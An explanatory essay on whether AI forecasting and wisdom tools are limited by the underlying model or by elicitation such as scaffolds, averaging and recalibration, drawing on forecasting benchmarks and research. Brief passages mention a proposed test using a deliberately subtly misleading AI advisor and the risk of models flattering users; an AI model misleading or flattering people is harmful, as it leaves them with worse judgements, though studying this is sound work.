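# Are AI Wisdom Tools Limited by Model Capability or by Elicitation?

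## What capability and elicitation mean, and how to tell which one limits a tool

AI wisdom tools are software systems that help people judge what will happen, what to do or what is right. Nearly all of them run on a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, which a large company has trained at great cost. The people who make the tool rarely change the model itself. They write instructions for it, connect it to a search engine, have it answer the same question several times and design the page where the user reads the result. When the advice is poor, the cause may be the model or the work done on top of it, and builders and funders disagree about which is more common.

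Forecasting has the most developed tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from mid-2026, describes a trial of a tool from the company FutureSearch. The blog's author asked how likely the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States was to halve by 2040. The system used several copies of its model to research parts of the question. It took five minutes, cost $8, and gave an answer of 7% with 212 sources. Its reasoning was that too many things would have to go right, from the biology of more than 200 viruses to public willingness to use a nasal spray. A human superforecaster, someone with a proven record among the most accurate forecasters, put the chance at 5 to 10%.

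Strategy tools are further behind, and the clearest example is still a plan. *Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, outlines "scenario planning on tap". The user types in a situation and a proposed action. The model plays each of the main actors, and a "game master" model decides what follows from their choices. The system repeats this hundreds of times and reports which outcomes recurred and which moments they depended on. Forethought thinks current models could already run a basic version.

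The philosopher Peter Singer has a chatbot that draws on his writings about animals and global poverty. *Introducing Peter Singer AI* (Singer, 2024) describes a program that answers users and also asks them hard questions, as Socrates did.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting gets more attention than strategy or ethics in this debate, largely because it has a ground truth, meaning an agreed correct answer to score outputs against. For a forecast, that answer is whether the event happened.

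The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, averaged over questions. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and a 30% chance that a strike will end this week, and both happen, the first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.265. Lower is better and zero is perfect. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, slightly better than this forecaster did. Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

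A Brier score means little unless you know how hard the questions were, because anyone can score well on easy ones. The forecasting website Metaculus therefore also uses a peer score, which measures a forecaster's accuracy relative to others who answered the same questions. A positive score means the forecaster was more accurate than the others on average. A tool's peer score can fall even if the tool is as good as before, because other forecasters improved.

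Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so researchers often backtest a system by scoring it on past questions with known outcomes. Backtesting can mislead if the system's search engine returns an article written after the event.

### From a general model to a forecasting tool

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that plans its steps, runs searches, calls it repeatedly and combines its answers. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out a recipe that later systems mostly follow. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, measures what several of the steps add by backtesting on 498 questions from ForecastBench, an academic forecasting test.

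The scaffold first splits the question into parts. A model that writes one search query about who will win an election will look for polls. Halawi and colleagues also had the model write sub-questions, which led it to look up campaign finances and economic indicators.

How much a tool gains from search depends on how it searches. In the 2024 system, a program sent the model's queries to news services, and a cheaper model rated each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words and discarded those with low ratings. Alur and colleagues let the model choose each new query after reading the results of the last, which cut the Brier score from 0.1230 without search to 0.1140. With a poorer search service and queries fixed in advance, the score was 0.1217, hardly better than without search.

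A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a model first summarises the remaining articles. The forecasting model then reads the summaries, reasons in writing and gives a probability.

It does this several times, because the same model can give quite different numbers for the same question. Averaging them helps for a purely arithmetical reason. If a forecaster says 100% half the time and 0% the other half, its expected Brier score is 0.5, but the average of its answers, 50%, scores 0.25. Real runs differ less than that, so the gain is smaller. Averaging ten runs improved Alur and colleagues' score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a similar result on other questions, where averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a search service improved the score from 0.152 to 0.142.

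More elaborate ways of combining forecasts can do worse than plain averaging. When Alur and colleagues had a model read ten forecasts and write its own final number, it gave outliers too much weight and scored 0.1168, compared with 0.1140 for the average (lower is better). A supervisor that ran new searches to settle disagreements among the ten, and overrode the average only when highly confident, scored 0.1125. With only 498 questions, that 0.0015 improvement over averaging could be due to luck.

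Last comes recalibration. Models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so the scaffold pushes them outward. Alur and colleagues used Platt scaling, which here means multiplying the log odds of the forecast by a constant, the square root of 3:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = √3 × ln(p / (1 − p))

The correction moves a forecast of 60% to about 67%. If the event happens, the squared error drops from 0.16 to 0.11. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.36 to 0.45. The correction therefore improves the score on average only if events that the model rates at 60% happen more than about 63% of the time. It helped these models, improving the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

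Builders have kept to this recipe. *LEAP* (2026) still describes recent systems as combinations of decomposition, search, averaging and calibration, though it replaces the final step. Its model judges each piece of evidence separately, and an explicit probability formula combines the judgements. Some teams also use fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples or rewards for a particular task. Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on written forecasts that had beaten the human crowd. To compare models with little scaffolding, testers use a much simpler baseline bot, with one search, one simple prompt and a few repeated runs.

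### Capability, elicitation and the gap between them

Capability is what a model could do at a task if people used it as well as possible. Elicitation is everything people do to draw out that capability, including prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and interfaces. The elicitation gap is the difference between how well the model performs in actual use and how well it could perform with good elicitation.

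Nobody can observe capability in this sense, because nobody has tried every way of using a model. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses a practical substitute, which is the performance likely to be within reach after a plausible amount of further work. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes a model's possible behaviour as a region. Better elicitation enlarges the part of the region that testers have seen, but the true boundary lies somewhere outside that part. Any measured score is in effect a lower bound on capability.

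The gap can still be measured crudely. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on the original wording of a question with the share of questions it gets right in at least one paraphrase, and finds the second substantially higher. Some of the difference must be luck, since more attempts give the model more chances to guess right. A user who doesn't know the answer also can't tell which paraphrase produced it. Alur and colleagues had the same problem when they asked a model to pick the best of its ten forecasts. The picks scored 0.1191, worse than the average of all ten.

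Writers use "base model" to mean different things. Strictly, it means the raw network after its first training on large amounts of text, before it learns to follow instructions. Halawi and colleagues, however, use it for models that have already had further training, and Astral Codex Ten uses it for ChatGPT and Claude as they come out of the box. METR (2024) tested GPT-4 as a base model in the strict sense, and it completed 5% of 195 fairly easy tasks that required independent action. After OpenAI's further training, it completed 30%. METR's best scaffold raised this to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so elicitation can also lower performance.

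Whether an improvement counts as capability or elicitation depends on the starting point. Measured from the raw network, most of the improvement METR found was elicitation done by OpenAI. For a small team that pays for access to a finished model, OpenAI's work is already part of the model, so it counts as capability. "Underlying model" is the safer term for what such a team starts from.

METR also sorts individual failures by how easily they can be fixed. A failure is "spurious" if a small fix would remove it on almost any task, such as when a bug cuts off the instructions or the model submits an answer without checking it. It is "real" if no obvious fix exists, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Some failures fall in between because a fix that helps on one kind of task does harm on another. METR calls these guidelines informed guesses, and two of them can conflict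 in forecasting. METR lists poor calibration as a real failure, but it also treats errors that run in one direction as a mark of a spurious one. Forecasts that stay too close to 50% err in one direction, so one line of arithmetic can correct much of the error.

### Which input binds

We can write performance as a function of two inputs, P = f(M, E), where M is the quality of the underlying model and E is the elicitation effort. The bottleneck is the input whose improvement would raise performance most for the same effort. A tool with a bad scaffold can still be limited by its model, if a month spent on the scaffold would raise performance less than a month spent moving to a better model.

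Two inputs are substitutes when having more of one makes the other less useful, and they reinforce each other when it makes the other more useful. Recalibration reinforces the steps before it, because it improves the scores of forecasts on the right side of 50% and worsens the scores of those on the wrong side. Market prices and search overlapped only slightly on 76 questions taken from prediction markets. Search improved the model's score by 0.031 without the market price and by 0.028 with it. Showing the model the price without search improved its score from 0.116 to 0.103, which is 42% of the improvement from search alone. Alur and colleagues nevertheless interpret their results as showing that the two are substitutes, which seems plausible because a market's price already reflects a lot of news.

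Suppose a team has a forecasting tool with an old model and a simple scaffold. Moving to the next model would take the team one month, and so would building a richer scaffold.

| Version of the tool | Brier score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Old model, simple scaffold (the present tool) | 0.220 |
| Old model, rich scaffold | 0.212 |
| New model, simple scaffold | 0.190 |
| New model, rich scaffold | 0.165 |
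| Next model after that, simple scaffold | 0.182 |

At the start, a month of work on the scaffold would gain 0.008 and a month on the model would gain 0.030, so the model's capability is the main limit. Perhaps the model can't keep track of more than three articles, so a scaffold that fetches thirty is mostly wasted on it. Once the team has upgraded the model, the same scaffold work would gain 0.025, because the new model can use all thirty articles, while moving to the next model would gain only 0.008. Elicitation is now the main limit, even though the scaffold hasn't changed.

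The reverse could also happen. Suppose the new model plans its own searches so well that the rich scaffold raises the score only to 0.188. The model and the scaffold are then substitutes, the scaffold adds 0.002, and the model still limits the tool after the upgrade. The team has to run the versions to find out which case applies.

### Limits outside the model and the scaffold

That comparison assumes a trustworthy score, and many wisdom tools lack one. Forethought notes that a scenario about 2030 can't be checked until 2030, and that comparing it with past events or expert opinion only partly solves the problem. Ethical conversations are even harder to score. In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) gave models different personas and had them talk through six moral scenarios. A "virtue exemplar" did best overall, a "guardian angel" did better in bioethical crises, and a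 Socratic questioner was better at prompting reflection on existential dilemmas. A persona is an easy form of elicitation to add and evidently changes the conversation, but the ranking depends on whether one wants comfort or reflection from a moral assistant. A team that can't tell which of two versions is better can't deliberately improve either the model or the scaffold, so evaluation becomes the limit.

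People may also fail to use a good output. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two forecasting systems about a US–China treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. His own movement is putting money and effort into such a treaty. The systems put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He kept his hopes because he thought such questions were probably outside what these systems are good at. He may be right, but either way a better model or scaffold would not have changed how he used the numbers.

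Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* names all four of these limits (model, development effort, evaluation, and adoption and trust) and says that the main one has changed over time. It adds that most tools can become fairly useful by relying only on the model's general good sense, and that the lack of a way to measure quality becomes a problem when builders try to make them excellent.

For a small team or its funder, which of the two limits a tool determines whether spending money on it would achieve anything that waiting for a better model would not. A modest grant won't cover training a better general model, but it can pay for scaffolds, test questions and trials with users. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that such work can be worthwhile even if the next model makes it obsolete, provided the gain falls in a critical period. The relevant quantity is lead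 time, which is how many months sooner a team reaches a given performance with a scaffold than by waiting for a better model. For forecasting, Astral Codex Ten cites a Metaculus estimate of nine months.

Funding for these tools is small compared with the cost of training a model. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on AI tools for forecasting and reasoning through its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in February 2026, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It is now winding down its Forecasting Fund and expects to support fewer projects than it had announced. The Future of Life Foundation's *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship* paid $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work in 2025. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Philosobot*, a joking chatbot that introduces people to research in practical ethics, drew on a university seed fund. Budgets like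 these can cover some serious elicitation, since METR hopes that a small, experienced team can carry out the level it recommends within a month.

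## Theoretical arguments for each limit

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, defends building scaffolds that the next model may make obsolete. It argues that when models improve quickly, a tool that arrives a few months early can be much better than anything else available at the time.

### Why a few months might matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that companies will build most valuable applications soon after models make them possible, so nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. But money and talent are still flowing into AI because, at any given time, some opportunities have not been taken up. Outside effort might bring fashionable or obviously profitable applications forward by only weeks or a few months, but it might bring others forward by many months, or even years, where the commercial incentive is weak or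 few people have thought of the idea.

They describe four ways to speed up a tool. A team can collect data, such as a record of mistakes people have made in big decisions, which developers could use to train an advisor to catch such mistakes. It can also write scaffolds, persuade AI companies or governments to spend computing power on the tool, or work on the things around the model, such as the interface, a trusted brand or the privacy protection some users will insist on. A small group can start on most of this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually takes agreement among many parties.

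Small gains in time matter most when they change the order in which two capabilities arrive. Suppose that in 18 months AI systems will be able to help people design dangerous viruses, and that a system for detecting outbreaks early will be ready in 20 months. Finishing the detection system three months sooner would make it available before the AI systems have that ability.

It would take some luck for a three-month speed-up to get the detection system ready before the rival capability. Suppose the gap between them could be anything up to two years either way, with every length equally likely. The speed-up then reverses the order only if the detection system was going to be late by less than three months, a chance of 3 in 48, or about 6%. If the stakes are a pandemic, 6% is a lot. Most forecasting and strategy tools have to be ready by a date, such as a vote on a treaty, rather than before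 a rival capability, and they are worth much less if they are late.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists several ways the gain from building a tool could be lost. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. Where they haven't, a charity's project may displace work that a company would have done, and progress then returns to its old path. Later, cheap automated programming may let anyone reproduce the tool for almost nothing. The underlying technology can also change, as it did for older translation software when deep learning (the training of large neural networks) arrived.

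The appendix responds that the market may take a year or two to adjust, and that builders can pick work where these effects are weak. That means applications few customers will pay for, or work that depends on human participants, which automation speeds up less. It also recommends good datasets over scaffolds written for one model, because a dataset will probably still be useful when the model changes.

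So when is a short-lived scaffold worth building? Roughly, when

(L − a) × v + K > C

Here L is the lead time in months, a is the number of months before people start using the tool, v is what the improvement is worth to them each month, K is the value of whatever outlasts the scaffold, and C is the cost. Metaculus estimates a lead of nine months for forecasting. As an invented example, suppose users need four months to adopt the tool, the improvement is worth $10,000 a month, and the scaffold costs $60,000. The remaining five months of use are worth $50,000, so the project loses money unless it leaves behind something worth at least $10,000, perhaps a set of resolved questions or a group of users who will try the next version.

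The nine-month figure is also right only if nobody else would have released a similar scaffold. If a competitor would have released one in three months, L is three months, and the tool loses its advantage before anyone has adopted it.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on better models is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that can use more compute are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks researchers go wrong by planning as if the amount of compute were fixed. They try to improve their systems by building in what they know about the problem, while the cost of compute keeps falling exponentially.

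The first example in Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is chess. Many researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and they were dismayed in 1997 when a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

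A forecasting scaffold contains a good deal of this built-in knowledge. For example, it tells the model to split the question into parts before searching because good human forecasters do that. If Sutton's pattern holds, the scaffold will help at first, then stop improving, and eventually do worse than a model that has learned its own way of forecasting from a very large number of examples. It might even make a capable model's forecasts worse if its fixed steps stop the model from following up on what it finds.

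Other parts of a scaffold are on the winning side of Sutton's argument. Running a model ten times and averaging the answers requires almost no knowledge of forecasting, only compute. The trouble is that averaging soon runs out. Let B be the squared error of the model's average answer and V the variance of its answers from run to run. The expected Brier score from averaging n independent runs is then

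B + V/n

The gain that Alur and colleagues got from averaging ten runs implies that V, the error that averaging can remove, is about 0.0047, and B, the error that remains, is about 0.1135. Averaging a thousand runs would reduce the error by only about 0.0005 more than averaging ten did. To get below 0.1135, the team would need better evidence, a correction such as recalibration, or a better model.

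Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but he objects that working on it takes researchers' time away from general methods. This objection has little force against a small team, which was never going to train a general model. The team can build a scaffold, wait, or spend the money on something that lasts longer.

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), where "epistemics" means the ways people and institutions work out what is true, Lukas Finnveden expects much of the work that improves tools now to be irrelevant within a couple of years. To find work that lasts longer, Finnveden recommends choosing problems that more compute won't solve by default and that industry doesn't already have strong reasons to work on. Making models better at long tasks would help forecasting tools a great deal, but industry already has strong reasons to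 do it.

One project that Finnveden thinks passes is a system that produces its own forecasting questions. One model writes questions about what tomorrow's newspaper will report, others forecast the answers, and another reads the paper the next day and scores the forecasts. More compute then means more training data. Questions that take one to twelve months to resolve would supply too little data for this, so Finnveden would have models try different ways of reasoning on them and then teach the models whichever worked. For questions that take longer than a year, there would be no outcomes to train on, so training would rely on human feedback, guided by what had worked on the shorter questions.

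Old events could supply questions that span longer periods if someone trained a model only on text from before a certain date. This is difficult because websites update old articles, and new text mistaken for old can give away the answer. The opposite mistake only wastes a little data. Training on text in date order might also make the model worse, and a developer has to commit to it before a big training run starts. A small team could run the early trials, but probably only a large company could train a leading model this way.

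Forecasting does worse on Finnveden's second test now than it did in 2024. FutureSearch and Bridgewater both have serious forecasting systems, and Forethought wrote in 2026 that people are probably already willing to invest in better ones. It suggested that the most useful thing to fund might be data infrastructure, including models with strict cutoff dates.

### Whether today's models are already good enough

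Even if scaffolds don't last, current models might be good enough for tools that nobody has bothered to build. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen (2025) argued that they are. Ozzie Gooen runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which makes software for estimation and decision analysis. An "AI intellectual" is a system that can handle questions such as which public companies would be better off firing their chief executives, or how to divide resources among causes.

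Gooen has two main reasons for thinking this is within reach. First, the writers and forecasters Gooen's circle trusts most rely on public information and careful analysis, so a machine wouldn't need special access either. Second, while building Squiggle AI, a program that automates decision analysis, Gooen found that basic prompts and some ordinary software made a language model's results much better.

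The first reason shows that secret information isn't the obstacle, but not that careful analysis is easy for a model. Plenty of people read the same public sources as a superforecaster and forecast worse. The second reason is one developer's impression, without measurements.

If Gooen is right, most of the remaining work is building software. A tool that advises on strategy needs databases, a record of its earlier forecasts, a web interface and programs that revise its estimates when news comes in. That is a lot to build for a small prize, and the tool would be awkward for researchers to study because its builders keep changing it.

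AI companies may build some of what scaffolds do into their models. Chatbots asked to change one sentence in a long document used to rewrite the whole thing. A scaffold could avoid this by asking the model only for the changes and inserting them with ordinary code, but the company that made the model could also fix the problem for everyone at once. Companies could build in long-term planning too. A client's private records and the habits of its staff would be harder to build in.

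Gooen is more pessimistic about demand, arguing that few people care much about accurate analysis and that many bad decisions come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, which better advice doesn't fix. Gooen guesses that improving an organisation's overall strategy by 20% might raise profit growth by only 0.5%. Weak demand supports the claim that the market leaves gaps, since companies won't rush to build tools that few people will buy. But it also lowers v, the monthly value of the improvement, so a neglected tool may not be worth building.

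### How the limit moves

According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, model quality was the main limit around 2024. But by 2026, Forethought thought many useful tools could probably work with existing models, and some could already be very useful if anyone put in the effort.

The evidence for Forethought's account is mostly that nobody has built the tools, which would also be true if nobody wanted them. Even if a useful tool needs only a few months of programming, a better model might be the best way to improve it afterward. Forethought also says that model quality is probably still a constraint on how good the tools can be.

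Forethought expects AI systems to take over more and more of the research and programming. Anyone with a large compute budget could then use it to do a great deal of design, engineering and experimentation, and so build strong tools quickly. Compute already helps produce better models, so the limit would move to whatever compute provides slowly or not at all.

Trust is one such thing, because people trust tools with a good record, and a record takes time to build. A tool that many people already use also has more chances to build one. Forethought worries that an early, mediocre tool could keep its position this way, especially if it promotes itself and disparages its rivals. Forethought still favours getting some tools into use early, partly because some tool will have the first-mover advantage anyway. That only helps if the first movers deserve more trust than the people they shut out, and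 presumably every first mover will believe they do.

Another limit is human judgement. Forethought thinks coding agents became so good partly because it is easy to check whether a program works. Where no such test exists, people can label answers or make design choices themselves, but their time becomes the main expense once machines do nearly everything else. Forethought advises starting early on data that only people can supply, such as judgements about what wise decisions look like or recordings of researchers' discussions. It also suggests that groups with good incentives but little money publicly test other people's tools, which could cost less than building their own.

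### Where nothing scores the answer

Every example in Sutton's essay has a score. The rules of chess determine who won, and engineers can compare a speech recogniser's output with a transcript. Search needs a way to tell good options from bad, and learning needs feedback. More compute will produce more answers to whether a promise to a dying friend still binds, but it won't show which to keep. So Sutton's history gives no direct evidence that more compute beats hand-built methods in ethics. It doesn't show that hand-built methods win there either, because the person writing a moral scaffold also has no score.

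In a 2026 interview on Forethought's podcast, Wei Dai discussed whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading models will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, has long written about this problem. Dai attributes such a lag to AI systems learning much less from each example than people do and making up for it by training on far more examples. They can therefore overtake people in games, mathematics and coding, where examples and scores are plentiful, and still do badly in philosophy.

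Dai has compared philosophy with the hands in early AI-generated pictures. Image models could produce a convincing landscape but gave people six fingers, partly because their training pictures showed few hands clearly. Good philosophy is likewise a small part of the text language models are trained on. Hands are easier to fix, though, because anyone can see when one is wrong and a developer can take more photographs. Nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy or easily tell how well a model is doing at it. Dai thinks high-level strategy may be easier than philosophy because, although feedback is scarce there too, the goal is clearer and a model can build up from smaller strategic problems that are easier to train on.

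The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, pointing out that evolution selected for reproduction, not for solving philosophical problems, yet the general reasoning ability it produced also let people do philosophy. Models that become very capable in other areas might pick up philosophy in the same way. The post rates current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students, and gives perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. It concedes that careful reasoning may only make a set of beliefs more consistent, which doesn't help if the starting points are wrong.

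The post also proposes two ways to make up for the missing score. One relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Philosophers would grade a model until it was somewhat better than they are, and that model would grade the next. A small grading mistake could pass from each model to its successor and grow, a problem Forethought raises about any scheme in which AI systems judge other AI systems.

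The other proposal comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI. Developers would train several very capable systems that weigh evidence in different ways, some relying more on intuition and others preferring simple theories. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then give the philosophical questions to the one that did best. Developers could use compute to do the selecting, so Sutton's argument would apply again, though indirectly. But this works only if the habits that make a good forecaster also make a good moral philosopher. Dai is suspicious of that assumption because people understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does.

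Finnveden makes a similar bet on forecasts more than a year ahead and proposes a check. While one team looks for methods that work on shorter questions, a second would try to make an AI advisor as subtly misleading as possible. If people who took its advice made terrible forecasts without noticing, nobody should rely on people to spot bad advice about the distant future.

In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Chris Leong, who works on AI safety, suggests that model quality may matter less for wisdom than for other things. Leong imagines people and AI advisors helping each other become wiser, which would in turn help them build better advisors. Leong thinks relatively weak models might be enough to start this process, since the wisest people we know aren't all exceptionally clever.

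The comparison is shaky because a wise person of ordinary intelligence has lived for decades among other people and understands much that a weak model may not. Leong also weakened the claim in a note about o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. Its success suggested that using more compute on each answer would matter more than Leong had assumed.

In *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong discusses problems with several training methods. The standard method would be to have people rate answers for wisdom, but people disagree about what wisdom is, and it shows only over many situations and a long time. Users also tend to reveal their own views in how they phrase questions, which makes it easy for the model to flatter them. Leong considers working out the principles of wisdom first, but doubts that this would be easy even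 with fifty years to do it. A system that picked from a fixed stock of wise sayings would be safer but too weak.

Leong prefers to fine-tune a separate model on the words of each person the developers consider wise. It is hard to check whether advice is wise, but developers can ask a living person whether they would have given it. If the person is dead, developers can hold back some of that person's writings from training and test the model on those. A user could consult several of these models and have them argue with one another.

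This provides a score where there was none, but the score measures resemblance to the person being copied. A perfect copy of a foolish adviser would get full marks, so the approach depends on whom the developers choose to copy. Leong accepts this, and thinks choosing people openly is better than hiding the same subjectivity in a large number of ratings. The practical difficulties are getting permission and collecting enough good material. Living participants would have to answer questions, including the ones the model was least sure about, and explain reasoning steps they would normally skip.

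## Controlled experiments that change only the model or only the scaffold

Forecasts can be checked against what happened, so researchers can give the same questions to different models and scaffolds and compare the scores. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang et al., 2026) combined four models with up to six scaffolds each and tested every combination on the same questions about the next day's news.

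A program reads 125 websites each day and writes questions whose answers nobody knows yet, such as how many kilograms the winner of a weightlifting final will lift. The systems forecast before the event, so they can't find the answer through the search engine, as they could in a backtest. After the event, OpenAI's coding agent Codex looks up what happened and scores the forecasts. Every scaffold had the same search tool and used the prompts that its developers had released.

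ReAct, the simplest scaffold, is a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching. MAS is a group of model copies that divide up the work. OpenClaw, DeerFlow and MiroFlow are more elaborate research agents. Chen and colleagues built Branchus, in which one group of agents looks for evidence and another turns it into a forecast. Both groups use a library of written tips drawn from earlier forecasts.

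The table shows each combination's Bradley–Terry score, which estimates its strength from its wins and losses against every other system. On each question, the system with the better forecast wins. A system with a score of 60 should beat an average opponent about 60% of the time. Multiple-choice and numeric questions count equally, and each spread is the highest score minus the lowest.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.8-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Spread across models |
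|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 47.9 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 42.0 | 11.4 |
| MAS | 51.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 | 41.6 | 14.3 |
| OpenClaw | 47.1 | 53.4 | 48.2 | 51.2 | 6.3 |
| DeerFlow | 45.5 | – | 47.4 | 48.2 | 2.7 |
| MiroFlow | 50.6 | 40.7 | 53.9 | 46.0 | 13.2 |
| Branchus | 62.2 | 57.9 | 56.4 | 53.1 | 9.1 |
| Spread across scaffolds, without Branchus | 6.0 | 14.3 | 8.5 | 9.6 | |
| Spread across scaffolds, with Branchus | 16.7 | 17.2 | 9.0 | 11.5 | |

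Without Branchus, the average spread is 9.6 points across scaffolds and 9.6 points across models. With Branchus, the scaffold spread rises to 13.6 and the model spread is 9.5.

One bad result strongly affects these averages. With GPT-5.6 Sol, MiroFlow did more than four times worse on numeric questions than the other scaffolds, which looks more like a bug than a weak design. Excluding both that result and Branchus, the average spread is 6.4 points across scaffolds and 8.5 across models. So among ordinary scaffolds, the model mattered at least as much as the scaffold, and the case that elicitation matters more depends on Branchus.

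Branchus beat the best of the other scaffolds by 10.7 points with Qwen3.8-Max, but by only 2.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.9 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger gain to Qwen being the most capable of the four models. With the other scaffolds, though, Qwen averaged 48.5, behind DeepSeek at 51.7 and GPT at 50.6. Perhaps Branchus elicits an ability in Qwen that the other scaffolds don't. Its designers may also have developed it mostly on Qwen, or the larger gain may be due to chance, which can't be ruled out because the scores come without margins of error.

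The best model also depends on the scaffold. GPT was the best model with ReAct and OpenClaw, DeepSeek with MAS and MiroFlow, Claude with DeerFlow, and Qwen with Branchus. A team that chooses its model using one scaffold and then switches scaffolds could easily end up with the wrong model.

### Why accuracy barely moves

All 23 systems got between 69.5% and 73.8% of the multiple-choice questions right. Those percentages are consistent with a 256-question test, on which the best system would have answered 189 correctly and the worst 178.

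Accuracy measures only whether the option a system rated most likely came true. If a system raises its probability for the right answer from 55% to 85%, its accuracy stays the same, even though the forecast is much more useful. Different scaffolds also tend to pick the same favourite. In the weightlifting final, one lifter had declared a total 10 kilograms above anyone else's, so more research would hardly have changed the pick. When a favourite loses, there is often no warning in the previous day's news.

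The Brier score does improve when the probability on the correct option rises from 55% to 85%. Chen and colleagues add up the squared errors over all the options, so their scores run from 0 to 2 and aren't comparable with the scores of about 0.11 that Alur and colleagues report. On a question with two options, the change would cut the score from 0.405 to 0.045. The 23 systems scored between 0.331 and 0.376, and Branchus had the best score with three of the four models.

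Scaffolds differed most on the numeric questions, where a system gives ranges instead of picking an option. The weighted interval score adds the width of each range to a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If a system is 90% sure that the winning total will be between 250 and 270 kilograms and the winner lifts 265, the score is the width, 20. If the winner lifts 272, the penalty is 20 times the 2-kilogram miss, so the score is 60. A range from 240 to 280 would have scored 40 in both cases. A system therefore does best when the width of its range matches how much it knows.

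With Qwen, Branchus had a relative interval score of 0.737, compared with 0.871 for the next-best scaffold (lower is better). Its lead in Brier score was small, 0.336 to 0.343, so most of the 10.7-point advantage comes from numeric questions. The Bradley–Terry method ignores the size of each win, so a scaffold that is slightly better on most questions can score well above 50 without reducing the average error by much.

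### What training and written tips added to Branchus

Branchus also involves training, so its lead isn't purely a scaffold effect. The outcome of an event appears on the web soon afterwards, so a model trained to forecast with a search tool can learn to look it up. Chen and colleagues therefore saved the evidence their search agents found while each question was open, and trained only the agents that turn evidence into forecasts.

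They used reinforcement learning, giving the model a reward of 1 if the option it rated most likely came true and 0 otherwise. In tests on two models, multiple-choice accuracy rose by 1.3 points for both, while a numeric score rose by 0.31 for one and 0.38 for the other. The accuracy gain looks small given that the reward was based on accuracy. Their explanation is that accuracy is too coarse a measure to show most improvements in probability.

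Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GLM-4.7-Flash, which isn't in the table, on successful forecasts. Two rounds, with 600 and then 1,000 examples, lowered its Brier score from 0.651 to 0.636 and then 0.630. They describe the Branchus scores in the table as the combined result of training, tips and harder practice questions. But outsiders have little access to the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, so the advantage with those two models presumably comes from the scaffold and the tips.

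One of the tips came from a question about a drug for a rare bone disease. The question was which decision the US Food and Drug Administration would make public by the Friday night before a Saturday deadline. In earlier cases with weekend deadlines, all six approvals were public by the Friday, but only two of six rejections were. The tip was to estimate separately what the agency would decide and whether the decision would be public in time. With the tip, Branchus raised its probability of an announced approval from 52% to 56%, and the approval was announced that Friday. This is circular evidence, because the tip came from an earlier attempt at the same question.

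Larger tests are more informative. Tips from 88 past forecasts improved Branchus's Brier score by 0.007, tips from 186 by 0.012 and tips from 262 by 0.013. Chen and colleagues say that the gains compound, but they seem to level off. On familiar types of question, the tips cut the number of tool calls per question from 32 to 18. On unfamiliar types, tool calls rose from 30 to 34 and the average numeric error fell from 3.40% to 2.31%.

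FutureX, an outside leaderboard that sets new forecasting questions every week, gives some support. It ranked Branchus, running on the model GLM-5.1, first in three of four weeks in August and September 2026. In the 17 August ranking, Branchus had averaged 53.6 points, compared with 46.5 for a rival scaffold on a compressed version of the same model and 44.7 for GPT-5.5 with a plain search tool, though the entrants hadn't all competed for the same number of weeks. Chen and colleagues describe the lead over second place as a 195% improvement in rating, from 0.39 to 1.15, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

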